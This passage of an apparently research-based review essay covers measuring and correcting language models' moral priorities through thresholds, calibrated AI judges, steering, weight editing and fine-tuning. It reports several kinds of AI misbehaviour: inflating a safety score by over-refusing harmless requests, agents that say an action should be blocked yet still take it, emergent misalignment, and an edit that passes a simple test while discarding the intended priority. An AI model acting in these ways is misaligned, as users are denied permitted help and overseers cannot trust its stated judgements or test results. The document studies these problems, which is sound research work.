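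The estimated dimensions are also unlabeled, and their directions are arbitrary. In the example, a researcher could replace harm and disloyalty with "overall badness" and "more harm than disloyalty", and the formula would fit equally well. The original weights of 2 and 1 would become 2.12 and 0.71, and the swapped weights of 1 and 2 would become 2.12 and −0.71. Overall badness now has the larger weight in both cases, so ranking the weights by size would show no change in priorities. To make the weights interpretable, the researcher has to fix the dimensions in advance, for example with cases that contain only harm or only disloyalty.

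The safety benchmarks show why several dimensions can be necessary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one dimension explained only 47% of the variation in 134 language models' estimated abilities on the eight benchmarks, compared with 69% for two and 77% for three. They named the three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They consider at least two well supported and the third less certain.

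Refusal strictness behaves like a threshold, in that models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones that looked harmful. The correlations between refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones were −0.67 to −0.77. Truthfulness was nearly unrelated to strictness. An average over the benchmarks would combine strictness and truthfulness, so a company could raise its model's safety score by making the model refuse more of everything.

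### Few models and many questions

Exams usually have thousands of students and perhaps a hundred questions, while studies of language models often have thousands of questions and only tens or hundreds of models. An audit of an update may have only two models, the old version and the new one.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a new respondent. In the paper's simulations, the uncertainty in a question's difficulty and discrimination fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. The uncertainty in a model's ability fell with the square root of the number of questions. By the same logic, a test with many questions but few models can measure each model's severity precisely even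 when its estimates for each question are poor.

Variants of one model may not count as separate respondents. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 36 of the 192 models in the safety study, and models from one family are likely to respond similarly. Takayama and Shimizu warn that such similarities can violate the assumptions behind their standard errors.

Discrimination estimates can be unstable, as the safety study shows. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the language models into two halves, picked the 25 questions with the highest discriminations in one half and re-estimated their discriminations in the other. On AdvBench, these questions kept only 28% of their original discrimination. Adding a prior, which pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised this to 68%. Without a prior, an analyst who picked the questions with the highest discriminations would mostly have picked ones whose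 estimates were high by chance.

Recording probabilities can make up for some of the shortage. Takayama and Shimizu ran simulations that started with 100 models with only right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with recorded probabilities improved the estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. Takayama and Shimizu assumed that the probabilities were less noisy than single answers and had the same average, which may not hold if the two kinds of data come from different prompts.

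For an audit of two versions, it is most practical to calibrate the test on a much larger group first. Sachdeva and Boudol could estimate the severity of a single language model because thousands of people had already set the scale. With the cases and questions fixed, a researcher only has to estimate a few numbers for each version: its severity and a short list of interactions chosen in advance. A full multidimensional model has far more parameters. The one Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted directly to the safety questions had up to 25,000 for 134 language models, and they used it only to check a simpler analysis. With two versions and no calibrated scale, a regression on cases with known considerations is a better way to test for new priorities.

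## What moving a threshold can repair

Li and colleagues argue that correcting a severity threshold is easier than retraining a model's priorities. It certainly takes fewer resources, because anyone who can see a model's scores can move the threshold without changing the model. But moving the threshold only corrects errors that leave the cases ranked in the right order.

### Why the order of cases stays the same

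Suppose a model gives every case a score and condemns those above a threshold. The order of the cases stays the same if a researcher adds the same number to every score, multiplies every score by the same positive number, or applies any other transformation that keeps higher scores higher. The model therefore always condemns the cases at the top of the same list, and only the cut-off point moves.

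A threshold can split a ranked list of n cases in only n + 1 places. For the four cases in the harm and disloyalty example, it can therefore produce only five of the 16 possible sets of verdicts. Moving the threshold can produce the verdicts someone wants only if every case they want condemned scores higher than every case they want acquitted.

The lenient model, with its intercept of −2.5, meets this condition, so adding 1 to its scores restores all four original verdicts. If the model outputs probabilities, the same repair lowers the cutoff for condemning from 50% to 27%, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.

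The model with swapped weights does not meet this condition, because it scores the disloyal act (0.5) above the harmful one (−0.5). The original model condemns the harmful act and the act that is both harmful and disloyal. The table shows how many verdicts match the original model's at every possible threshold.

| Threshold | Acts condemned after the swap | Matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | None | 2 of 4 |
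| Between 0.5 and 1.5 | Both | 3 of 4 |
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Both, disloyalty only | 2 of 4 |
| Between −1.5 and −0.5 | Both, disloyalty only, harm only | 3 of 4 |
| Below −1.5 | All | 2 of 4 |

A threshold can get at most three out of four judgments right, because any threshold that marks the harmful act as wrong also marks the disloyal one as wrong.

Before moving a threshold, a researcher can check how well the model's existing order separates cases that should be condemned from cases that should not. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case of the first kind scores above a randomly chosen case of the second. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) used it to compare commercial moderation services without depending on any one threshold. The AUC is 1 for the lenient model and 0.75 for the swapped one, and no increasing transformation of the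 scores can change either number.

The same offset corrects the error whether the threshold rose or the model began to rate every case as less harmful.

### Estimating the offset

The researcher first has to choose and state whose verdicts the model should match. They could come from the previous version of the model, a company's moderators or a sample of users in one country. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared AI judges with experienced workers. They call these workers "target raters" and do not treat them as an objective standard. An offset makes a model agree with its target raters on average, even where the raters are wrong.

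The next step is to collect the target verdicts on some cases and find the number b in:

corrected log-odds = z + b

Logistic regression with the slope fixed at 1 sets the intercept b so that the model's average corrected probability equals the share of cases the raters condemned. In the four-case example, the lenient model's average probability is 31% and the original model's is 50%. Adding 1 to the lenient model's log-odds raises its average to exactly that of the original model.

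The standard error of b is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). With 200 labelled cases and p near 0.5, the standard error is 1/√(200 × 0.25), or 0.14 in log-odds (about 3.5 percentage points). A 95% interval therefore extends about 7 points either way.

The researcher then tests the offset on cases not used to estimate it, because the offset was chosen to make the averages match on the original cases. Even a good match on new cases isn't enough, because the swapped model's average probability is already 50%, so the procedure would return an offset of zero and the model would seem to need no repair.

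Testing each consideration separately exposes the problem. Among harmful acts, the swapped model's average probability is 60% and the original's is 72%. Among disloyal acts, the swapped model's is 72% and the original's is 60%. With 100 held-out harmful cases, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so this test would detect the 12-point gap roughly four times in five. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes a more formal version, which adds features of the cases to the correction and tests which ones explain the remaining differences between LLM and human judgments.

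Rare considerations are the hardest to check. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audited a video moderation system and found that it wrongly flagged harmless items 8 percentage points more often when their language was unidentified than when they were in English. But the test set had only 12 harmless items in unidentified languages and 46 in English. A test this small had about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and could reliably detect only gaps of at least 36 to 41 points. A separate threshold set from so few items would be mostly guesswork.

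### How well corrections work for AI judges

Many companies now use language models to grade the output of other models, so researchers have tested these corrections more thoroughly on AI judges than on moral verdicts.

A constant error is easy to remove. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) simulated a judge whose scores on a five-point scale were off by 0.71 on average. A correction with an offset and a slope, fitted to 100 labelled answers, brought the average within 0.08 of the reference scores. The correlation with those scores was the same after 1,500 labels as after 100, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one doesn't change a correlation. A flexible curve fitted to 1,500 labels raised the correlation slightly, from 0.896 to 0.922, but it also kept the answers in the judge's order. Morandi warns that if the fitted slope is close to zero, the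 judge's scores barely follow the reference and no correction will help.

Lyu and Thompson used real ratings from workers, who scored AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the 33 versions of AI judges accepted between 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 97.9% (Llama 3.3). A judge could order responses well and still rate them too high or too low. Opus and a specially trained judge ranked pairs of responses about equally well, but their average ratings were 4.4 points apart.

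Lyu and Thompson then corrected the ratings with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never goes down. This removed almost all of the average error on held-out tasks, but applying the cut-off of 7 to the corrected ratings still typically misjudged the acceptance rate by 10.7 percentage points. The correction predicts the average rating, and these predictions are less spread out than real ratings, so too few of them reach 7. When the researchers fitted the probability of acceptance directly, the error in the overall rate fell to 0.1 points or less. An audit of moral verdicts should likewise fit the verdicts rather than an average severity rating.

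Matching the acceptance rate is weak evidence that the judges' individual verdicts are accurate, though, because predicting the same probability for every response matched it just as well. The corrected ratings explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings, although some of the rest must be disagreement among workers, since only one worker rated each response.

Corrections can also lose information. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 scores from medical experts to correct a panel of AI judges that was too strict. The correction raised every score, but the maximum was still 5, so the scores of the best diagnoses moved closer together. Moral severity ratings would have the same problem if a correction pushed many cases to the top of the scale.

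If only the overall rate matters, the researcher can correct it without changing any verdict. Let sensitivity be the share of truly bad cases that the model condemns, and specificity the share of innocent ones that it acquits. Then:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a model condemns 40% of cases, and its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%, the true rate is about 43%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides confidence intervals for this correction that account for uncertainty from both the test cases and the labelled ones.

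### Corrections that depend on the case

A more flexible correction adds different amounts to different kinds of case. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) gives a simple form in which the corrected log-odds are a multiple of the original log-odds, plus a constant, plus a term for features such as the topic.

Correcting scores by the type of case can change the order of cases, so it can repair more than moving a threshold can. If the researcher adds 1 to the swapped model's score for harmful acts and subtracts 1 for disloyal ones, this restores the original formula, −1.5 + 2H + 1D. But someone has to determine whether each new case involves harm or disloyalty before correcting its score. The correction also doesn't change the model itself, which still has the swapped priorities wherever the correction isn't applied.

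*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tested case-dependent corrections on judges that choose the better of two answers. Such judges can favour an answer because it comes first, is longer or was written by a related model. The tests covered these three biases on five datasets, except for one combination that lacked data. In all 14 combinations tested, the case-dependent correction left a smaller error than any single correction applied to every case. The judge's agreement with people also rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. The improvement was largest on the largest datasets. The method can do little for groups that are rare or absent in the labelled data.

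*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends setting corrections separately for each domain and measure. Simple corrections suited most measures, but the AI judges differed from people most on safety, where the researchers still want human review.

### Where there is a threshold to move

Moving a threshold requires a score, which moderation classifiers provide. The service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide returns a yes-or-no flag for a text and a score for each category of harmful content. Developers can use these scores to decide which texts to send to human reviewers. Some newer services return a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question, so a developer can set the probability an answer must reach before software acts on it.

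Ratings from AI judges also have thresholds, but there are often only a few to choose from. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to rate whether AI assistants had understood the danger in a request, and chose a cut-off by comparing its ratings with the majority view of three people on 225 exchanges. According to that majority view, the assistants understood the danger in 66.2% of exchanges. A cut-off of 3 gave 62.7% and a cut-off of 4 gave 56.9%, so the researchers chose 3, which also agreed best with the human majority on individual exchanges. They could not adjust the cut-off more finely because the ratings were whole numbers.

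An ordinary chatbot reply has no score attached. If someone asks whether a friend behaved badly and gets three paragraphs of advice, there is no number to add 1 to. A researcher can ask the question many times and count the verdicts, but a company can't do that for every user. It has to change the instructions instead, or steer the model by altering its internal state while it runs. (Developers can also edit a bias inside the network, but that changes the model itself.)

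Instructions are less precise. In Li and colleagues' test with 30 stories, asking models to keep their standards the same across languages prevented only a few of the flips. An intervention can also merely shift a threshold when its designers want it to do more. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested one that made models less responsive to social pressure. The models gave in less often to harmful pressure on moral questions, but their response to helpful pressure fell by nearly as much, so they were no better at telling the two apart.

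With agents, which take actions such as running commands or changing files, correcting what a model says about an action may not change what it does. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models that sometimes judged correctly that an action should be blocked but still preferred to take it. The researchers found a change to each model's internal state that pushed its stated judgement towards "block". When they applied the same change at the standard strength while the model was choosing an action, it had at most 4% of the effect of a change designed for actions.

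The written verdict itself may matter more. In Mistral, one of the three models, the preferred action did shift strongly when the verdict switched between "allow" and "block". A developer can also set a real threshold by having separate software stop any action whose "block" score is too high, but this doesn't change the agent's own preference.

Measuring this gap requires a baseline, because a model can answer differently when asked what is right and when asked what to do simply because the questions differ. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) therefore repeated its scenarios without the pressure to misbehave and counted only the additional gap that the pressure caused.

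### Separate thresholds for languages and groups

If a model is too lenient only in Chinese, the obvious repair is a different threshold for Chinese. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well separate thresholds work, though not on moral questions. They sent 1,000 voice-assistant-style requests, each in 51 languages, to three services that return a probability with each answer. Software acted on an answer if its probability was at least 90% and otherwise passed the request to a person.

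This one threshold affected languages unequally. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of English requests automatically, but 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones, partly because it was less accurate in those languages. But even among requests that the services answered correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often.

Yao and colleagues then gave each language its own threshold, aiming for an error rate of 5% among the answers the software acted on. On new requests, the average error rate was close to 5%, but about half of the individual thresholds exceeded it. This is expected when thresholds are fitted to meet a target exactly, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to aim below 5%. The share of requests handled automatically also remained 17 to 19 points higher in English. Separate thresholds evened out the error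 rates, but they couldn't make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in Swahili.

Translating every request into English before sending it reduced the original gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. This works because it changes the scores themselves. Translation is riskier for moral dilemmas because it can change what the case seems to be about.

The main difficulty is getting enough labels. With 500 labelled requests per language, a procedure that guarantees the 5% limit with 90% confidence found a usable threshold in 87% of attempts for Microsoft's service, 78% for Perplexity's and only 18% for OpenAI's. Labelling that many requests in each of 51 languages would take 25,500 labels.

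The developer may also have to collect them again after each update. OpenAI warns that policies based on its moderation scores "may need recalibration over time" because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. Among Sunkavalli's essay graders, a correction that was perfect for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have left the next version, 4.6, marking 133 points too low.

Fairness is harder to settle. A common threshold can make more mistakes for one group than for another, but separate thresholds can give different verdicts to two people whose cases have the same score, only because they wrote in different languages. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) used separate thresholds to equalise recall, the share of the relevant cases in each group that a model catches. Recall rises as a threshold falls, so only one set of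 thresholds equalises it while keeping the total number of selected cases fixed. The researchers checked these thresholds on later groups of people, which is a good example for audits of updates to follow.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can't equalise every measure. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) considers the share of flagged cases that deserve the flag. If every case in a group is flagged, this share equals the group's base rate, the proportion of all its cases that deserve a flag. Raising the threshold normally increases the share. If half the comments about one group are hateful and a fifth of the comments about another are, thresholds can equalise the share only at 50% or more.

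The number of thresholds also grows quickly. A separate offset for each of the 14 groups in Sachdeva and Boudol's study, in each of ten languages, would require estimating and maintaining 140 offsets.

### Does context act like a constant offset?

If a change of context moved every verdict by the same amount, one offset per context would correct the shift. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, from March 2026, offers some evidence that verdicts do move this way. The researchers built a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice from 302 dilemmas in which a person can keep or break a moral rule. In one, the only way to save kidnapped hostages is to kill the gang's leader.

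They then added context that tends to make people more willing to break the rule. A consequentialist version mentions the benefits, such as preventing further crimes by the gang. An emotional version describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a relational version replaces the hostages with "your family". There were 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational versions. The counts differ because not every kind of context suited every dilemma. GPT-4o wrote the versions and the researchers reviewed them. They asked 22 models about each version 60 times, each time in a fresh session, and varied the form of the question and the order of the options.

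Without the added context, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Context made nearly all of them more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The consequentialist version had the largest effect on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotional and relational context. Among open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, newer models were more sensitive to context than older ones, while newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were less sensitive than their predecessors.

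The evidence for a constant offset comes from comparing models. The researchers plotted each model's average probability of breaking the rule with context against its average without context. For all three kinds of context, the slope of the fitted line was close to 1, so models that strongly favoured the rule without context shifted about as much as undecided ones.

This supports a simple correction less strongly than it seems to. With only 22 models, the true slope could be somewhat above or below 1 even if the estimate is not significantly different from 1. The shift is also constant in probability, not in log-odds. Going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81 in log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41, so a log-odds offset fitted to one model would be wrong for another that starts at a different probability. Most importantly, a constant average shift across models doesn't mean that a single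 model shifts equally on every dilemma.

A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas suggests that the shifts vary. People moved most in response to relational context (12.2 points), then emotional (10.5) and consequentialist (8.3), whereas most models responded most to consequentialist context. The researchers also checked whether models shifted most on the same dilemmas as people. For the best-matching model from each of six providers, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.61. If the shift had been the same on every dilemma, any correlation would have been noise.

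A model's agreement with people on the plain dilemmas didn't predict whether it responded to context as they did. OpenHermes, an older open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the plain dilemmas, but its shifts in response to emotional context matched theirs best, at 0.61. An offset that makes a model agree with people on plain cases may therefore still leave it disagreeing with them when context is added, such as when the hostages are family.

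The researchers also tried to control the sensitivity directly by steering Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the model's internal state on each dilemma with and without the context, and subtracted one from the other. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the context had changed the answer more, to get a direction that represents the context's influence. While the model answered 32 new dilemmas, they multiplied this direction by a number between −5 and 5 and added it to the internal state at one of the model's middle or later layers.

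Positive multiples strengthened the effect of context, and negative ones reduced it to zero and then reversed it. Written instructions also worked, and suppressed the effect of consequentialist context more than steering did. But the strength of an instruction can't be finely adjusted, and the researchers found it hard to word one that worked reliably across dilemmas. Steering lowered scores on tests of knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points. It also requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tried it on only one model.

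The strength of steering can be adjusted, but unlike moving a threshold, steering may shift some cases more than others, which can change their order. Someone who uses it to make a model stricter should compare the ranking of cases before and after, and refit the weights.

### When to leave a difference alone

Some differences in leniency need no repair. Contextual MoralChoice describes three views of how a model should respond to context. The model could decline to judge moral dilemmas, apply rules consistently so that its verdicts are predictable, or weigh circumstances as people do. The paper suggests that a legal system might need the second and a personal assistant the third. On the third view, a model would be faulty if it became no more lenient when someone's family was in danger. The developer would still have to decide whose sensitivities to copy.

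The same applies to languages, since a model may have learned each language's moral associations. If Chinese-speaking raters are also more lenient about the same stories, using one threshold for both languages would make the model less accurate for those raters.

Whether a difference is local adaptation is therefore partly an empirical question, and the verdicts of local raters are the best evidence. For Ernie, the available evidence points away from adaptation. On the Chinese dilemmas, it was already more lenient than the original Chinese answers when the prompt asked for reasoning in English, and the Chinese prompt moved it further from that local standard. (A new survey of Chinese readers would be more convincing, because those answers were not written for the stories that Ernie judged.)

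Even a difference that matches local opinion can cause trouble. Li and colleagues point out that users get different verdicts without knowing it. A bilingual employee who asks about the same workplace dispute twice could be told in English that they were wrong and in Chinese that they were right. Users of a website that applies one set of rules to everyone can also reasonably expect the same threshold in every language, whatever raters in each country would prefer.

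## Changing the weights: correction, editing and retraining

Moving a threshold can't restore reordered priorities, but restoring them doesn't strictly require retraining, which Li and colleagues treat as the alternative. From least to most invasive, a developer's options are to reweigh the considerations outside the model, steer its internal activations, edit its stored parameters, fine-tune it lightly or repeat its whole post-training. The less invasive methods, however, need information about the model that developers often lack.

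### Reweighing considerations outside the model

The least invasive repair is the case-dependent correction of scores, which offset the effect of the swapped weights by adding 1 for harmful acts and subtracting 1 for disloyal ones. The developer has to know both sets of weights to calculate it.

Labelling mistakes lead directly to wrong verdicts. If the labelling software misses the disloyalty in a harmless betrayal, the score stays at 0.5 and the model still condemns the act. If the software wrongly detects harm in an innocent act, the correction raises the probability of condemnation from 18% to 38%. The correction also does not change the model's explanation, so a user might see a verdict of "not wrong" above an explanation of why loyalty is important.

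### Steering internal activations

Steering usually adds the same direction to a model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state, in every case. Suppose the model's score were a simple weighted sum of its activations h, with weights u. Adding a direction s at strength α would give:

u·(h + αs) = u·h + α(u·s)

The last term is the same for every case, so steering would only shift the threshold. In real models, the layers after the point of steering can make the effect larger for some cases than for others. Even so, a developer can't assume that a direction labelled "loyalty" changes the weight of loyalty, because it may just make the model stricter.

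Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, used a more precise method to make models reason from utilitarianism and deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules) in chosen proportions. They found one direction for each framework, here called u and d, and moved the activations by the smallest amount that satisfies:

k(d − u)·h′ = ln(share of deontology/share of utilitarianism)

Here h′ is the activations after steering and k is a scaling constant. With Llama-2-7B, a request for 60% utilitarian reasoning produced 62%, and all eleven settings came within five percentage points of the request. Writing the proportions into the prompt instead pushed the results toward the extremes, with a request for 80% producing 99% and a request for 40% producing 10%. Steering was less exact in Vicuna, another older model of similar size, where the largest error was about 14 percentage points.

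These percentages measure which framework the model names at the start of its answer, not what it decides. The right side of the equation is also the same for every case, so the method overrides any tendency to rely more on duties when a case involves a promise. That may suit someone who wants to simulate a viewpoint, but the effect of a restored weight should depend on the case.

Steering a model towards one value also tends to move others. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested this with 20 values based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism tend to go together, while opposites such as self-direction and conformity tend to conflict. Some steering methods derive a steering direction from the difference in activations between answers that express a value and answers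 that don't. Others adjust the direction until the model gives the desired answers. Both kinds promoted the target value about equally well, but only the first kind moved the other values in a pattern resembling the circle.

A developer who tested only the target value would miss this difference. Even the human-like pattern would be an unwanted side effect for a developer who wants to change only one weight, because steering towards benevolence would also promote universalism.

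Steering can also correct one behaviour while leaving much of the misalignment in place. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers on unrelated questions from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to at least 74.6%, above the 56.3% it scored before the training. But 20.8% or 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned, depending on the steering method.

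### Editing two promise weights

Editing changes the model's parameters directly, without further training. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) tested whether an edit could change one trade-off and leave everything else intact.

In the main experiment, a small model chooses between two workshops. One part of the model, the reader, works out from each description how many people the workshop would help and whether the organisers have made no promise, an ordinary promise or a formal pledge to run it. The model then picks the workshop with the higher score:

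score = number of people + promise weight

The promise weight is zero if there is no promise. In training, the model learned weights of about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a pledge. An ordinary promise therefore counted as much as about 12 extra people. The tests never involved more than six extra people, so the model should always have chosen a promised workshop over an unpromised one.

Ji lowered the weights to 2.5 for an ordinary promise and 4.5 for a pledge, so three extra people should outweigh a promise and five should outweigh a pledge. In one recorded example, the edited model kept an ordinary promise to help three people when the alternative helped five (5.5 against 5), but broke it when the alternative helped six. It kept a pledge to help three people when the alternative helped six (7.5 against 6), but broke it when the alternative helped eight.

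The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model made the stated choice in both orders of the options, averaged over six training runs. "Gap" is how many more people the unpromised workshop would help.

| Version | Kept ordinary promise, gap 1–2 | Chose larger group over ordinary promise, gap 3–6 | Kept pledge, gap 1–4 | Chose larger group over pledge, gap 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
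| Only the ordinary weight lowered | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both weights lowered | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Random edits of the same size | 56.7% | 47.5% | 97.9% | 6.7% |

The edit changed the intended choices, and the model still kept the small-gap promises. The model also remained as accurate as before at saying which workshop had the stronger promise and which helped more people. The result was 83.3% rather than 100% because the reader misread the number of people in every wrong answer, sometimes confusing it with a room number, and not because the edit failed.

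Lowering both weights had one side effect, which was to reduce the difference between a pledge and an ordinary promise from 12 to two. A pledge to help three people then ties with an ordinary promise to help five, at 7.5 each, and the model picks whichever comes first. This caused 36 new failures when Ji reversed the order of the options. Each weight affects several trade-offs, so a developer has to check all of them.

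### A shortcut that passes the simple test

In another experiment, Ji trained 12 small networks to answer three questions about a pair of workshops: which to choose, which keeps the promise and which helps more people. Each question had its own parameters. Ji then copied the parameters for "which helps more people" over those for "which to choose", so a request for a recommendation returned the answer to the factual question of which workshop helps more people.

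The edit raised the share of conflicts in which the networks chose the larger group from zero to 100%, and their factual answers stayed correct. A simple test would score this as perfect, but promises no longer affected the networks' choices. Ji rescored the answers against a conditional target, which was to keep a promise when the groups differed by one or two people and choose the larger group when they differed by three or more. The edited networks met the target in every large-gap case and no small-gap case. For example, they abandoned a promised workshop for four people to help five.

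A test with only large gaps can't distinguish a lower promise weight from a weight of zero. With the same shortcut, the model with two promise weights also matched the proper edit on large gaps, but it kept none of the ordinary promises at small gaps and only 16.7% of the pledges.

Changing parameters can also damage the abilities that a good decision depends on. In an earlier experiment with simpler networks, Ji took a single large training step towards choosing the larger group. This changed the choice in 97.9% of the conflicts, but accuracy at identifying which option helped more people fell from 100% to 85.2%. When asked which option helped more people, one network picked an option that helped one person over an option that helped two.

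Moving the parameters towards those of a network already trained to choose the larger group caused no factual errors. A change of the same size altered choices only in the conflicts with the largest gap, and a change twice as large altered them in every conflict. After an update that reorders priorities, the developer usually still has the previous version and could try moving the parameters part of the way back to it. However, Ji's two networks differed only in how they had learned to resolve conflicts, while a real update also changes much that the developer would want to keep.

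A parameter edit can have the same effect as a threshold change. Ji also tested an edit to YOLO11n, a model that detects objects in photographs. The edit added ln 2 to three stored biases, doubling the odds that the model assigned to bottles, cups and bowls at its finest level of detection. The edited model found nine of 43 small objects instead of three, but its false detections of these classes rose from 15 to 24. Ji then left the model unedited and replaced each affected probability p with 2p/(1 + p), which also doubles the odds. This produced the same final detections as the edit.

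### How far this is from a language model

The model with two promise weights is unusually easy to repair because it first lists what each option contains, and two known parameters then determine how much promises count. Correcting the scores outside the model would have worked just as well, by subtracting about 9.5 from every option with an ordinary promise and 19.6 from every option with a pledge.

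A large language model has no known parameter that holds a weight of 2 for harm. The fingerprint summarises behaviour that may depend on billions of parameters, many of which also serve other purposes. Finding where a model computes something may not show where to edit it. Ji cites work by Hase and colleagues, who found that a standard method for tracing facts inside a model did not identify the best layer to edit.

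Ji also tried to train small language models on complete prompts, without the separate scoring formula, to prepare for a harder test, but none was reliable enough to edit. In three attempts, the models meant to learn the conditional rule chose the larger group in 11 to 78% of large-gap cases and kept 33 to 67% of small-gap promises, below the 90% Ji had required. No independent editor has attempted the repair yet, so the experiments show that a selective edit is possible when the weights are visible, but not that anyone can make one in ChatGPT or Claude.

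### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. The developer needs examples of the right answers, but doesn't need to know where the model stores its priorities. The main risk is that the model learns only to answer the training questions differently.

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tried to lower the importance of one value at a time in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten values, such as "I am always eager to set high standards" for achievement, and asked each model to rate them from 1 to 6. They then trained each model to rate every statement about the target value as 1 and to keep its original ratings for statements about the other nine. The training changed only a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter.

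On new statements, ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the change was fairly selective.

The effect on moral judgements varied more. Nie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label Reddit disputes with the value at stake and the verdict that someone who cared less about that value would give. They measured how far each model's probabilities moved towards that verdict, with partial credit for a neutral one. The average gain was 18.5 points for Qwen3, 10.6 for LLaMA 3.1 and 5.1 for Falcon3. Steering and direct preference optimization (DPO), another training method, had little effect with the same data or moved the models in the wrong direction.

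Conformity was the clearest failure. The models rated it lower after training, but their judgements moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording was the cause, because about three-quarters of the conformity statements used words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules" instead of describing something to pursue. When they rewrote the statements as actions, the average effect became positive in all three models. Rewriting the universalism statements in the opposite way turned Qwen3's gain of 14.6 points into a loss of 11.8.

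These gains don't establish that a weight has changed. Suppose that in most disputes about benevolence, someone who values it less would be expected to say the narrator did nothing wrong. A model that only became more lenient would then score a gain. To rule this out, a developer would need disputes where valuing benevolence less leads to a harsher verdict, and others where benevolence isn't at stake.

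### How much training reverses broad misalignment?

Some evidence about how much effort repairs take comes from a more severe fault. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training on about 120 examples of secure code then reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, reduced it to 0.5%. But the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned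 to their original levels after 180 training steps. Unrelated examples may therefore suppress the broad problem without removing its source.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compared many combinations of harmful and corrective training data. Misalignment was low after training on most of the corrective sets, regardless of which harmful data had caused it.

Corrective training can seem to work quickly because of an irrelevant feature of the examples, such as their length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it from further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and training on risky advice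 could misalign the model again. They studied only one model, but developers can easily match the length and style of corrective examples to those of the original data.

Repairs may also be easy to undo. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models quickly returned to their earlier behaviour when researchers reversed the direction of training. This happened after both harmful training and safety training, and the length of the first stage made little difference. If this applies to priorities, restoring ones that a model held until recently should take less training and last longer than teaching it new ones.

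None of these experiments reordered legitimate priorities, such as loyalty and avoiding harm, so 120 examples is not an estimate of how many that repair would need. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only two of 12 open models. Stopping the training earlier usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task.

### Repeating post-training

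Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model then learns, through preference optimisation, to favour answers that people or other models rated more highly. A developer who wants to change the model's priorities by adjusting its weights has to know which stage produced them.

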